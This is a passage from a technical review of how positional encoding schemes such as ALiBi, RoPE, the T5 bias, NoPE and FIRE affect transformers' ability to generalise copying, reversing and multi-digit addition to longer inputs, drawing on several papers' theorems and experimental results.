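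Singh and colleagues found this arrangement in a trained head that had to copy from two tokens back. The average query and average key pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. Rotating the key back by two positions raised the similarity to 0.83.

### Copying from K tokens back

The relative schemes were given the same test that showed position pinning in learned absolute positions. After training on sequences of at most 16 tokens, the model must copy the token $K$ places back. Chance accuracy is again 0.05.

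With ALiBi, accuracy was about 0.97 for $K=1$ but only 0.11 to 0.13 for $K=2$, where the head still attended one token back. A learned T5-style bias could select either distance, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 as the sequences grew to 48 tokens. RoPE stayed at 1.00 for $K=2$ but fell to 0.83 for $K=1$, even though $K=1$ looks easier.

The odd result for $K=1$ has to do with the query's own token, which is at distance 0. Singh and colleagues report that the rotary head's positional preference peaked at distance 0 rather than 1, and that the head used content to lower the score of the query's token with itself. ALiBi also favours distance 0, so its head presumably did the same. With the query's own token suppressed, the nearest remaining token is the target. This can't work for $K=2$, because the token between the query and the target is a random symbol with nothing to mark it as wrong.

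Han and colleagues got a much worse result for ALiBi on a similar task. Their single-head model scored 0.18 on the previous token at length 60, with a 12-symbol vocabulary. This may be because the usual recipe gives a single head a slope of 1/256, which barely favours one token over the next. A model with two layers and four heads per layer scored 1.00.

### Attention dilution

T5's decline illustrates a problem that affects every scheme. Softmax gives each token some weight, so a longer sequence leaves less for the target even if the target still has the highest score. Suppose the target's score is at least $\mu$ above every other score. Each of the other $L-1$ tokens then adds at most $e^{-\mu}$ times the target's term to the softmax total, and the target's weight is

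$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,e^{-\mu}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average size of the other tokens' terms relative to the target's. If $\bar r$ stays about the same, the weight falls roughly in proportion to $1/L$ once $L$ is large.

For the rotary head with $K=2$, Singh and colleagues measured a margin $\mu$ of 2.30. The formula guarantees a weight of at least 0.35 at 20 tokens and 0.18 at 48. The observed weights were 0.83 and 0.69, because most tokens scored well below the second-highest score. Accuracy stayed perfect because the target only has to outweigh the other symbols in the average. The T5 head lost accuracy faster because distant tokens share one bias, so their scores stop falling with distance.

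Dilution affects wider heads less because their additional rotary pairs produce a sharper peak. Splitting a fixed width among four heads lowered the average peak weight at 48 tokens from 0.69 to 0.30.

The bound also implies that guaranteeing the target half the weight requires a margin of at least $\ln(L-1)$, which is 2.7 at 16 tokens and 6.4 at the 603 tokens of a fully reversed, padded 200-digit sum. Training on short sums does little to raise the margin to that level.

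ALiBi largely keeps distant tokens out of the softmax total, but a steep head then can't use them. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the distance at which the bias makes a token's weight round to zero. It is 124 tokens for the steepest of 16 heads and 22,358 for the flattest. In a fully reversed sum, the steepest head can't reach the first operand when the operands have 62 or more digits.

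The rounding seems to do little harm. When Schröder and colleagues prevented it in language models with 148 million parameters, benchmark and retrieval results hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because a bias of about −88 leaves almost no weight even before rounding. Changing the shape of the bias had a much larger effect. Using logarithmic distances, with slopes adjusted to them, raised the score for finding a fact in text beyond the training length from 0.13 to 0.67 out of 1. This bias is close to KERPLE's logarithmic version, and it too always favours the nearest token.

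### One peak for every length

Dilution weakens a head that attends to the right place. Han and colleagues ask when a head that attends to the right place in short sequences also does so in long ones. They study a single head whose scores depend only on position, and for relative schemes they write the score as a function $\kappa(\delta)$ of the distance $\delta$. They assume that $\kappa$ has a single maximum, at some distance $c$, so the head attends exactly $c$ tokens back wherever at least $c$ tokens precede the query. Lengthening the sequence adds more distances, but their scores are all lower than $\kappa(c)$.

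Their theorem follows from this. Take a head of this kind that solves the task at the training length. As the sequence grows, the share of new positions where it finds the target approaches 1 if and only if two conditions hold:

- the required offset has the same value $\delta^*$ at all but a vanishing share of the positions;
- $\kappa$ has its highest point at $\delta^*$.

A scheme can therefore generalise to longer inputs on a task only if its formula allows attention to peak at the required offset. It isn't enough for the offset to stay small, because if it alternates between 1 and 2, a head with one peak attends to the correct position half the time.

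In the copying task, the second half of the sequence repeats the first, so the required offset is half the sequence length. The head must attend 10 tokens back in a 20-token sequence and 30 back in a 60-token sequence. A head whose attention peaks at an offset of 10 still attends 10 back at 60 tokens, so it misses every target.

Reversing fails sooner, because the required offset changes within a single sequence. With 20 tokens numbered from 0, the query at position 17 must attend 15 tokens back and the query at position 18 must attend 17 tokens back. Both distances are available to both queries, so the first requires $\kappa(15) > \kappa(17)$ and the second requires $\kappa(17) > \kappa(15)$. No function of distance satisfies both, so a purely positional head can't even fit the training sequences.

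ALiBi fails on easier tasks because its bias is a straight line, which is highest at one end. To single out a token in the middle, the bias would have to rise towards that token and fall after it. Since ALiBi's slope always penalises distance, its bias is highest at the query's own token. Both versions of KERPLE also fall steadily with distance, so the same conclusion applies to them. RoPE and the T5 bias can peak elsewhere, though T5 can do so only at distances that have their own bias value.

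To test the theory, Han and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 20 tokens. At length 60, single-head rotary models scored 1.00 on attending five tokens back and 0.87 on attending to the previous token, but 0.10 on copying. Across 35 combinations of scheme and task in single-head models, a calculation based only on the scheme and the required offsets separated the 6 that generalised from the 29 that did not. In deeper models, the prediction held in only one direction, because some combinations generalised although they had no positional way to do so under the theory.

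The theorem also doesn't cover functions with no highest point. For example, a bias that rises with distance selects the first token, however far back it is. The theorem also leaves out schemes such as FIRE, in which the bias depends on more than the distance.

### The same conflict in a sum

The theorem does not cover addition, just as it does not cover sorting, because the targets depend on content. The argument used for reversing suggests that a head also could not align the digits of a padded sum by distance alone, even though the layout alone determines where each column's digits are.

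In the fully reversed format, the second operand's digit is $n$ tokens back in an $n$-digit sum. When the model predicts the units digit of a three-digit sum, the correct digit is 3 tokens back and the plus sign is 4 back, so the head needs $\kappa(3) > \kappa(4)$. In a four-digit sum, the correct digit is 4 back and the tens digit is 3 back, so it needs $\kappa(4) > \kappa(3)$. A head that scores by distance alone can't align both sums. This conflict already arises in training if the data contain sums of two lengths.

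Reversing only the answer doesn't help, because the offsets to the second operand are then 1, 3, 5 and so on, the same as in the reversing task.

Models learn to add at several lengths, so they must combine distance with other information. The query may determine how far back to attend. Singh and colleagues tested a simple case in which the last token determined whether the head should copy from one or three places back. A single rotary head learned this perfectly at the training lengths. To add this way, a model would need an earlier layer to count the digits and pass the result to the query, and a longer sum would still require an offset never needed in training.

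*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of lookup with two tasks. In the number task, a number in the sequence indicates how many tokens to go back. In the letter task, the model has to find an earlier pair of symbols that contains a matching letter. The paper calls a head positional if it attends to particular positions regardless of which tokens are there, and symbolic if it attends to particular tokens regardless of where they are. The rotary model needed both kinds of head for the number task but only symbolic heads for the letter task.

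They also built a simple one-layer solution to each task and calculated how far the target's score can exceed the next best. For the positional solution, the gap in a sequence of $n$ tokens is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, roughly because $n$ keys share one circle, so some must be close together. This limit is 0.08 at 16 tokens and 0.002 at 100. For the symbolic solution, with a slowly turning pair and eight letters, the limit at 100 tokens is still 0.13.

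The trained models behaved in line with this. When Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the sequences with tokens that were not needed for the task, accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length. On the number task, high accuracy hardly extended beyond the original length.

The same contrast appeared in GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning turned off. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 0.1 on a one-step number task and above 0.65 on the letter version. This is weaker evidence about rotary positions because the developers have not published which position schemes these models use.

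Addition is closer to the number task because digits repeat in a long operand, so a symbolic head has nothing to match on unless the format adds a distinctive marker.

### The range of a rotary lookup

In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026), Jerad, Svete and colleagues prove that a rotary head can attend exactly $k$ tokens back up to a length that depends on the numerical precision. This limit exists because the rotations nearly repeat. The fastest pair turns one radian per token, so after 44 tokens it has made seven full turns plus 0.018 radians. If a head used only this pair, a token 44 places beyond the target would score 99.98% as much as the target. At 710 places, the difference is about two parts in a billion, which is too small to register in 32-bit arithmetic. Combining several pairs postpones the problem, but longer sequences still contain more distances at which the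 pairs nearly realign.

The standard angles never repeat exactly. With angles that do, the model can also determine a position's remainder after division by a fixed number, and so tell odd positions from even ones, for example. Jerad and colleagues trained models to recognise strings of even length, using training strings of up to 40 symbols. With suitably chosen repeating angles, the best model was perfect up to 500 symbols, the longest length tested. Models with standard rotary positions never generalised perfectly, whichever base replaced 10,000 in the formula for the angles.

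Rotation hurt length generalisation on another task in the same study, deciding whether a string starts with a particular symbol. The model has to use one distant token, and the exact distance is irrelevant. Models with no position scheme were perfect up to an average length of 470.5. With RoPE, the average was between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the base. When the question was whether the string ends with that symbol, RoPE did better than no scheme for six of the seven bases, all except the standard 10,000.

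The likely explanation is that rotation changes a distant token's score even when only the token's content matters. To compute a sum, the model may need to find the plus sign by its content, wherever it is, and also has to find a specific digit by its position.

### Five digits to fifteen in a padded layout

With a suitable layout, relative positions can let a model add numbers much longer than those it was trained on. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on up to twenty. The models were encoders, which have no causal mask, and they produced all the answer digits at once. In the main relative scheme, the model learns a vector $\mathbf{a}_{i-j}$ for each distance and adds it to the key, so the score is $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot (\mathbf{k}_j + \mathbf{a}_{i-j})/\sqrt{d}$. Unlike the T5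 bias, this lets the query influence which distance the head prefers.

The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The models with shared layers apply the same layer repeatedly. Base models have six layers and large models have ten.

| Model and position scheme | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute, best result of four models | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
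| Relative, standard, base | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Relative, standard, large | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative, shared layers, base | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Relative, shared layers, large | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

The best models reached an extension ratio of 3, but the result depended on the architecture. Making the standard model larger halved its accuracy on fifteen digits, while the model with shared layers improved from 31.2% to 98.3%.

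The layout explains much of the success. Jelassi and colleagues padded both operands on the right to the width of the longest test numbers, in training as well as in testing. With a width of three, 12 + 39 becomes 1 2 _ + 3 9 _, and the answer is 5 1 _. Answer digit $p$, counted from the left, is the model's output at position $p$. If the operands and the answer have the same number of digits, the matching operand digits are at position $p$ and, with a width of 20, 21 tokens later. These offsets are the same for five-digit and fifteen-digit numbers. The tasks that relative heads can extend to longer inputs also have fixed offsets.

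The alignment has exceptions. In 999 + 345 = 1344, the extra leading digit in the answer shifts all the others by one place, and a shorter operand shifts its own columns. But about four in five random pairs of numbers below 100,000 have five digits each, so most training examples follow the regular pattern, and the exceptions involve only a few other distances.

Absolute positions failed even in this layout. Padding tokens had occupied the later positions throughout training, so a lack of training for those positions doesn't fully explain the failure. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a model with absolute positions has to learn the rules of addition separately for each position, and the sixth place of an operand had never contained a digit during training.

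The padding also limits what the experiment demonstrates. The maximum width has to be chosen before training, and the total number of tokens never grows. The models were adding digits in places that had held only padding during training, in sequences of a familiar length. At twenty digits the operands fill the whole layout, leaving no padding between the first operand and the plus sign. No training example looked like that, which may partly explain why accuracy fell so sharply after fifteen digits.

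## Five position schemes compared on ten tasks

In a comparison published in 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a decoder with no position scheme (NoPE) ranked above all four explicit schemes on inputs longer than those in training, even though it gets the order of its tokens only from the causal mask.

The comparison used decoders trained from scratch for each task, with 12 layers and about 107 million parameters. The explicit schemes were sinusoidal APE, the T5 bias, ALiBi and rotary positions. Learned APE was left out because it has no vectors for unseen positions. All schemes used the same training settings, and each was run three times on each task with different random seeds.

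Two of the ten tasks were copying and reversing a list of words. Six were mathematical: addition, sorting, parity (whether a string of bits has an even number of ones), summing a list of digits modulo 10, evaluating polynomials, and following a chain of variable assignments. The last two, SCAN and PCFG, are established tests in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions or symbols. For the eight generated tasks, the training set had 100,000 examples with lengths from 1 to 20, and the test set had lengths from 1 to 40.

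Most models were almost perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, with the T5 bias close behind. ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary positions did only slightly better than sinusoidal APE. NoPE and the T5 bias also led within each of the three groups of tasks.

### Addition, copying, sorting and parity

An average rank only compares the schemes with each other, so a scheme can come first while getting most answers wrong. In the copying test by Shimizu and colleagues, NoPE got most of the longer problems wrong.

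The tasks also differ greatly in the positional information they require. Kazemnejad and colleagues wrote sums in ordinary notation without padding, as in 53726 + 1917, with a few words between the question and the answer. If the first number is longer and the answer has no extra digit, the offset from an answer digit to the matching digit of the first operand grows with the combined length of both numbers, while the offset to the matching digit of the second grows with the length of the first. Sorting doesn't require such offsets, because a model can find the next item by comparing values.

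In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) report results for each task for decoders with learned APE. They packed several examples into each training sequence and shifted them at random, so training updated every position vector.

| Task | Result on inputs longer than in training |
| --- | --- |
| Copying, all tokens different | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
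| Copying, only two symbols | No generalisation |
| Sorting | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 or more |
| Addition | No better than chance at 5 or more tokens beyond the training length |
| Parity | No better than chance at 5 or more tokens beyond the training length |

Results with the same position scheme range from perfect to chance. The two copying tasks differ only in whether tokens repeat. When they do, as in a long number, the model can't use token content to locate its position in the sequence.

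### How a decoder without positions can count tokens

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of a NoPE decoder can compute the absolute position of every token. Their construction needs a start token at position 1. The first entry of every token's embedding is 1, and the second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others.

One head builds its keys from the first entry alone, so all the keys are identical. At position $t$ the causal mask leaves $t$ visible tokens, all with the same score, and softmax gives each a weight of $1/t$. The head takes its values from the second entry, so its output is

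$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}.$$

With a start token in front of 356+940=, the equals sign is at position 9 and the head outputs 1/9 there. The layer's small feedforward network, which processes each position separately, then converts $1/t$ into the position $t$.

Their second theorem turns these absolute positions into relative ones in the later layers. Suppose two entries of the query at position $t$ are $(1, -t)$ and the matching entries of the key at position $i$ are $(i, 1)$. Their contribution to the attention score is

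$$1\cdot i + (-t)\cdot 1 = -(t-i),$$

which depends only on distance. The remaining entries can still compare the contents of the tokens. This particular term is ALiBi with a slope of 1, and so has the same limits. However, the first layer can write other functions of position as well. If it writes $\cos\theta t$ and $\sin\theta t$, for example, a later head can form the score $\cos\theta(t-i-c)$, which peaks $c$ tokens back as a rotary head's does.

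The construction is consistent with Cho and colleagues' proof that a one-layer NoPE decoder can hardly add. The first layer computes the positions, and only later layers can use them to determine where to attend.

Both theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that they work at every length. The values of $1/t$ get closer together as $t$ grows: 1/20 and 1/21 differ by 0.0024, but 1/200 and 1/201 by only 0.000025. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same number. Converting $1/t$ into $t$ also gets harder on inputs longer than those in training, because they produce smaller values than the network was trained on. NoPE can therefore have an untrained range of positions even though it has no untrained position vectors. A fixed feedforward network also computes a continuous function, which can't grow without limit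 as $1/t$ approaches zero, so it has a largest position it can output.

### Which tokens the trained models attended to

Kazemnejad and colleagues gave pairs of trained models the same SCAN examples and compared their attention weights. For each layer, they recorded the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the most similar pair of heads, one from each model. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. NoPE was closest to the T5 bias and furthest from APE and rotary positions at every layer and input length. They concluded that NoPE learns a relative scheme in practice.

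The measure is lenient, since one similar pair of heads is enough for two layers to count as close. A second comparison, on addition with written-out steps, averaged over all heads and layers and agreed with the first. NoPE and the T5 bias concentrated attention on two ranges, one near the current token and one far back. ALiBi attended mostly to nearby tokens, while rotary positions and APE spread their attention more evenly. NoPE and the T5 bias also performed best on this version of addition, but that alone doesn't establish that the attention pattern was the reason.

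### Scratchpads

A scratchpad is the intermediate steps that the model writes before the answer. For addition, each step could include the current digits, the calculation, its result, the new carry and the part of the sum still to be done. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried different combinations of these five components on the six mathematical tasks. The scratchpads made the sequences so long that the researchers cut the maximum training length from 20 to 8.

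A scratchpad helped only on addition, where it helped under every position scheme, though the choice of scheme still mattered. One possible reason is that the steps can rewrite the remaining sum. For example, after adding the units of 53726 + 1917, the model can write 5372 + 191. The next two digits to add are then always the one just before the plus sign and the last one written, so the model can find them without counting columns. It still has to copy the rest of the numbers correctly.

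The negative result for parity depends on the format. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues put a different letter before each bit, as an index hint, and had the model write the letter of each 1 followed by the running parity. For the bits 00110, written a0b0c1d1e0, the output is +c−d+, where + means even. With this format, all the models trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly. A scratchpad can also lower accuracy, as it did when they asked for one on finding the most frequent symbol in a list, a task models do well without intermediate steps.

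### Later tests of NoPE

Kazemnejad and colleagues then trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on code, with a context of 1,024 tokens. The table gives each model's perplexity on files of 4,000 to 4,250 tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Scheme | 1,024 tokens of context | 1,400 | 1,800 | 2,560 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoPE | 2.9 | 2.8 | 27 | 414 |
| ALiBi | 2.9 | 3.1 | 14 | 129 |
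| Rotary | 2.8 | 159 | 1,115 | 960 |

NoPE again generalised better than rotary positions, but it broke down before twice the training length. ALiBi also broke down before that point, but more gradually. After further training on the original tasks, the three models did equally well. This is weak evidence about length generalisation, because those tasks are far shorter than 1,024 tokens.

A likely reason for the breakdown is that NoPE learns positions that are specific to its training window. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models with 345 million parameters and a training context of about 8,000 tokens (8K). Most of their comparisons of position schemes used HiLS, an attention design that selects a limited number of text chunks for each query. They trained small networks, called probes, to read a token's absolute position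 from the model's internal vectors. They scored each probe by how much it reduced the error compared with always guessing the same position.

Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, this score rose from 40% to 47% for NoPE. Over the same period, NoPE's average accuracy at retrieving information from text rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. With HoPE, which keeps only the fast rotations of the rotary scheme, positions remained hard to read, with a score of about 15%, and retrieval stayed accurate even at 512K.

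This is a correlation in a handful of models, on retrieval rather than arithmetic, but it fits the construction above, in which absolute positions are a step towards relative ones. A NoPE model could attend much as a T5 model does within its training window, then lose the pattern outside it once it misjudges the positions. On the simplest task, finding a single fact, NoPE scored 92% at 16K and 44% at 32K. Rotary positions scored zero at 16K, while the T5 bias scored 96% at 512K. The two studies agree that NoPE and the T5 bias do better than rotary positions up to twice the training length, which is where Kazemnejad and colleagues stopped testing and where Hu and colleagues found NoPE beginning to fail.

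A longer sum has more tokens and also requires the model to attend over larger offsets. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated the two by keeping the context at 256 tokens and changing only the copying distance. Their eight-layer decoders learned to copy ten random numbers after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. In a second version of the task, the decoders copied only the even numbers.

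All the schemes worked at the delays used in training. At other delays, NoPE did best and rotary positions did worst, with ALiBi in between. The model had seen every position in training, so unseen positions cannot explain why rotary positions did so badly. Rotary positions failed when a familiar context required an unfamiliar offset, and longer sums also require unfamiliar offsets.

More varied training helped, but with diminishing returns. When Nevermann and Gros raised the longest training delay from 5 to 50, the models handled more unseen delays, but fewer relative to the training range. The scoring is also more lenient than is usual for addition, because each token is scored separately and the model sees the correct preceding tokens.

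A broader test gives less support to NoPE as a general choice. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared nine position schemes at three model sizes, with five runs of each combination. The schemes included the five from the 2023 comparison and a version of NoPE with a start token. They trained the models on inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They counted a task as solved if a single trained model exceeded 90% accuracy at every size, with accuracy corrected for guessing on tasks whose answer was a single symbol.

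Different tasks favoured different schemes:

- Sinusoidal positions generalised on looking up a numbered item in a list. The numbers never went past the twentieth item, so absolute positions suited the task.
- Relative schemes succeeded on finding the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what followed it.
- Only NoPE with a start token succeeded on matching brackets nested to any depth, in one run out of five and at one model size. The start token is also what the counting construction needs.

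No combination solved binary addition or parity. The addition problems gave the two operands one after the other, most significant bit first, with nothing to help the model locate digits. The addition result agrees with earlier failures on ordinary addition, but it doesn't show that the nine schemes are equally bad at it. The training set had only 8,192 examples. In separate experiments with rotary positions, models had trouble learning long sums even when they were trained and tested on the same length. Their accuracy improved with more data and varied widely between runs, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that the models could represent the solution but had trouble learning it.

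The 2023 ranking was therefore a fair guide to moderate extrapolation among the schemes it included, but the order changes with task and length. On addition, the learned relative bias FIRE later outperformed NoPE.

### RASP-L and the ban on index arithmetic

If the task matters this much, it would be useful to predict before training which tasks will generalise. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to do this using RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer layer. A RASP program can apply a function to each token separately, or select earlier tokens by a yes-or-no test and combine their values. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

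In their restricted version, RASP-L, a program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not add, subtract or halve positions. They argue that positions learned for such arithmetic on 20 tokens do not extend naturally to 50.

They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise in length if three conditions hold: a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them. The third condition explains why training on one length is so harmful. In their counting task, a model lists all the numbers between two given ones. Models trained on a range of lengths up to 60 or more counted almost perfectly up to 150, while models trained on a single length did not generalise at all.

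Addition fails the second condition, at least in ordinary notation. A program has to subtract $n$ from the current position to find the digit $n$ tokens back, which RASP-L does not allow. The carry is also an obstacle when the model writes the most significant digit first.

Index hints make the subtraction unnecessary. 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9, with a letter before each digit and the answer reversed. After writing the letter b, the model can find the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them. It locates the column by matching content, much as it does when copying a list of distinct tokens.

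Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested this on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. With hints and a reversed answer, most runs were perfect once the training sums went past 40 digits. With hints and the answer in ordinary order, the models generalised on random sums but not on sums with the longest carry chains. That also fits the conjecture, because the RASP-L program for ordinary order is much longer than the one for reversed order. When the training data included equal shares of carry chains of every length, the models using ordinary order generalised too.

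The conjecture has a weakness as a test because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. It is also of little use for predicting how far a model will generalise, or how a particular position scheme will affect generalisation. The ban on loops depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes programs for addition, parity and copying that repeat one RASP-L step as many times as the input requires. In its comparison, transformers that reuse their layers in the same way generalised better than the ordinary models.

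### C-RASP and its guarantee

C-RASP is a more formal language for which researchers can prove what is and isn't possible. Its programs move information between positions only by counting. For a property $B$ that each token either has or lacks, a program can compute

$$C(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : B(j)\,],$$

the number of tokens up to position $i$ that have the property. A program for balanced brackets, for example, counts opening and closing brackets and checks that the closing ones never get ahead. A transformer can do this with a head that attends equally to all visible tokens, as in the proof that NoPE can recover positions.

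*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects such programs to length generalisation. It considers an idealised learner that chooses, for each context length $n$, nearly the simplest transformer that is right on all inputs up to length $n/2$. If the task has a suitable solution, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough. In a suitable solution, absolute positions matter only through a pattern that repeats at fixed intervals, and any preference for particular distances stops at a fixed maximum. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP gives this guarantee for NoPE, and a version with some positional operations gives it for absolute positions.

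Binary addition requires looking back $n$ tokens for a digit, and because $n$ grows from sum to sum, no fixed maximum distance is enough. C-RASP therefore classes the task as hard, and Altabaa and colleagues found that it was. They compared seven theories of length generalisation, and C-RASP was the most accurate, with 13 of 16 predictions correct.

One of C-RASP's three wrong predictions bears on index hints. C-RASP predicts that finding the last occurrence of a symbol and reading what follows is hard, because its programs attend to all tokens equally and cannot match a query to a key. But small transformers generalised on this task to inputs of size 256 in 5 of the 27 combinations of position scheme and model size. Addition with hints relies on the same kind of lookup, so RASP-L, which allows matching, is the better guide to it, although RASP-L comes without a proof. The other two wrong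 predictions were about bracket tasks with limited nesting, which C-RASP rated as easy but no model solved at every length.

The guarantee also does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive known, but notes that no general procedure can compute the required length. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) derive an explicit length for a narrower class, NoPE transformers with fixed numerical precision. If two such transformers agree on every input up to a certain length $C$, they agree on all inputs.

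Training on random strings barely as long as $C$ would require a number of examples that grows like $s^C$, where $s$ is the number of different symbols, because so few of the strings would show the behaviour that matters. Somewhat longer strings show it far more often. In experiments with test strings five times as long as the training strings, models trained on the same number of tokens often did better with fewer, longer strings than with more, shorter ones. If the same holds for addition, training on a few thirty-digit sums could help more than training on many ten-digit ones.

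## Addition from 40 to 100 digits with FIRE and index hints

The best model that Zhou and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 40 digits added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. They trained it with the reversed format, randomised positions, a learned relative bias called FIRE, and index hints. Reversal simplifies the carry, while the other parts affect how the model finds the digits to add.

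### How FIRE turns distance into a bias

ALiBi and KERPLE always favour nearby tokens because their formulas fall steadily with distance. FIRE, short for "functional interpolation for relative positional encoding", lets a small neural network learn the shape of the bias instead. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, define the bias between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ as

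$$b = f(r), \qquad r = \frac{\ln(1 + c\,\delta)}{\ln(1 + c\,m)}.$$

Here $\delta = i-j$ is the distance, $m$ is the larger of $i$ and a threshold $L$, and $f$ is the small network, with 32 units in each hidden layer. Training also sets $c$ and $L$. Dividing the distance by the query position $i$ keeps the ratio between 0 and 1 at every length, because the causal mask keeps the distance below $i$. If the network received the distance alone, longer sequences would produce larger inputs than any in training.

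The logarithm spreads out short distances and compresses long ones, which gives the network more detail about nearby tokens. The threshold $L$ preserves exact distances in short sequences, because while $i$ is below $L$ the denominator is constant and the bias depends only on distance. In language models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested on 8,192, adding the logarithm improved predictions much more than adding the threshold. With both, FIRE reached a perplexity of 21.24 at 8,192 tokens, compared with 23.52 for KERPLE, the next best scheme.

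For addition, dividing by the query position almost compensates for the growing offset, but not quite. Take a fully reversed sum without hints. The model predicts the units digit of the answer from the equals sign, at position $2n+2$, and the units digit of the second operand is $n$ tokens back. With $c = 1$ and a threshold too low to matter, the network receives these inputs:

| Digits per operand | Query position | Distance | Distance ÷ position | Input to the network |
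| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 0.455 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 42 | 20 | 0.476 | 0.809 |
| 40 | 82 | 40 | 0.488 | 0.840 |
| 100 | 202 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.869 |

All the inputs stay within the range seen in training, but the input for the correct digit changes with the length of the sum. A bias that peaked at 0.765 would select the right digit in the ten-digit sum, but in the twenty-digit sum it would peak about 17 tokens back instead of 20. Neighbouring tokens also become harder to tell apart, because their inputs differ by 0.030 in the ten-digit sum and by only 0.002 in the hundred-digit one. FIRE can direct attention to roughly the right part of a long sum, but a small network can hardly single out one digit there.

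A high threshold doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues' language models learned thresholds between 1,200 and 1,600, well above the length of any sum discussed here. With $L = 1{,}400$, the inputs for ten and twenty digits would be 0.33 and 0.42. FIRE would then be a purely relative bias, which can't align sums of different lengths by itself.

FIRE is flexible. Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, it can reproduce the T5 bias, ALiBi and KERPLE up to any chosen length. In their trained models, some attention heads gave more weight to nearby tokens and others to distant ones.

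### Finding a digit by its hint

Index hints give the model another way to find the right digit. Zhou and colleagues pad both operands with an extra zero to make them as long as the answer, so 653 + 49 becomes 3560+9400=2070 in the reversed format. They then put a hint before every digit:

a3b5c6d0+a9b4c0d0=a2b0c7d0

Once the model has written a2b, it can find the digits after the two earlier b's with an induction head, which uses two attention steps. In the first step, each digit's position attends to the token before it and copies the hint. In the second, the b at the end of the unfinished answer attends to the digits that copied a b.

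The first step has an offset of 1 at every length, and the second compares content, so distance doesn't matter. This explains how Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got from 40 digits to 50 with learned absolute positions, which generalise badly on ordinary sums.

The RASP-L program by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues matches digits in a slightly different order. At each digit of the second operand, it looks up the digit with the same hint in the first operand and stores their sum. To write an answer digit, it looks up the stored sums for that column and the previous one. The previous column's sum and the answer digit already written there determine the carry. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not claim that trained models follow these exact steps.

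Longer sums need more hints, all of which must appear in training. If the units digit always had the hint a, training on 40 digits would leave out the later symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore made an ordered list of 102 symbols and started each training sum at a random place in it. Together, the short sums then include every symbol and every pair of neighbours in the list.

Training with random-start absolute positions also covers all the position vectors, but this method failed on long sums, which combine positions that never occur together in training. Hints largely avoid this problem because the model only has to match each hint symbol to another copy of the same symbol, and short sums train it on every symbol.

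Hints roughly double the sequence length. In this format, a sum of two $n$-digit numbers has $6n+8$ tokens instead of $3n+5$, or 608 instead of 305 for 100-digit numbers. Because attention compares every pair of tokens, the computation it needs roughly quadruples. The model also has to write the hints in its answer. A 100-digit sum uses 101 of the 102 available symbols, so longer sums would need a longer list.

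The usual format also assumes whole numbers of equal length. *The Imitation Game* (2025) adapts it to decimals by labelling digits outwards from the decimal point. Later schemes drop the hint tokens and put the same information into the position numbers.

### The 100-digit test

The main model had six layers and 25 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 30 million sums. For each sum, they chose a length between 1 and 40 digits and drew two numbers of that length. They tested it on 1,000 sums at each length. They trained ten models with each of four schemes and compared the best model from each scheme. The best FIRE model was nearly perfect up to 100 digits, while the best models with rotary positions, logarithmic KERPLE and NoPE visibly lost accuracy beyond 60.

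NoPE had ranked first in the comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues, which included neither FIRE nor hints.

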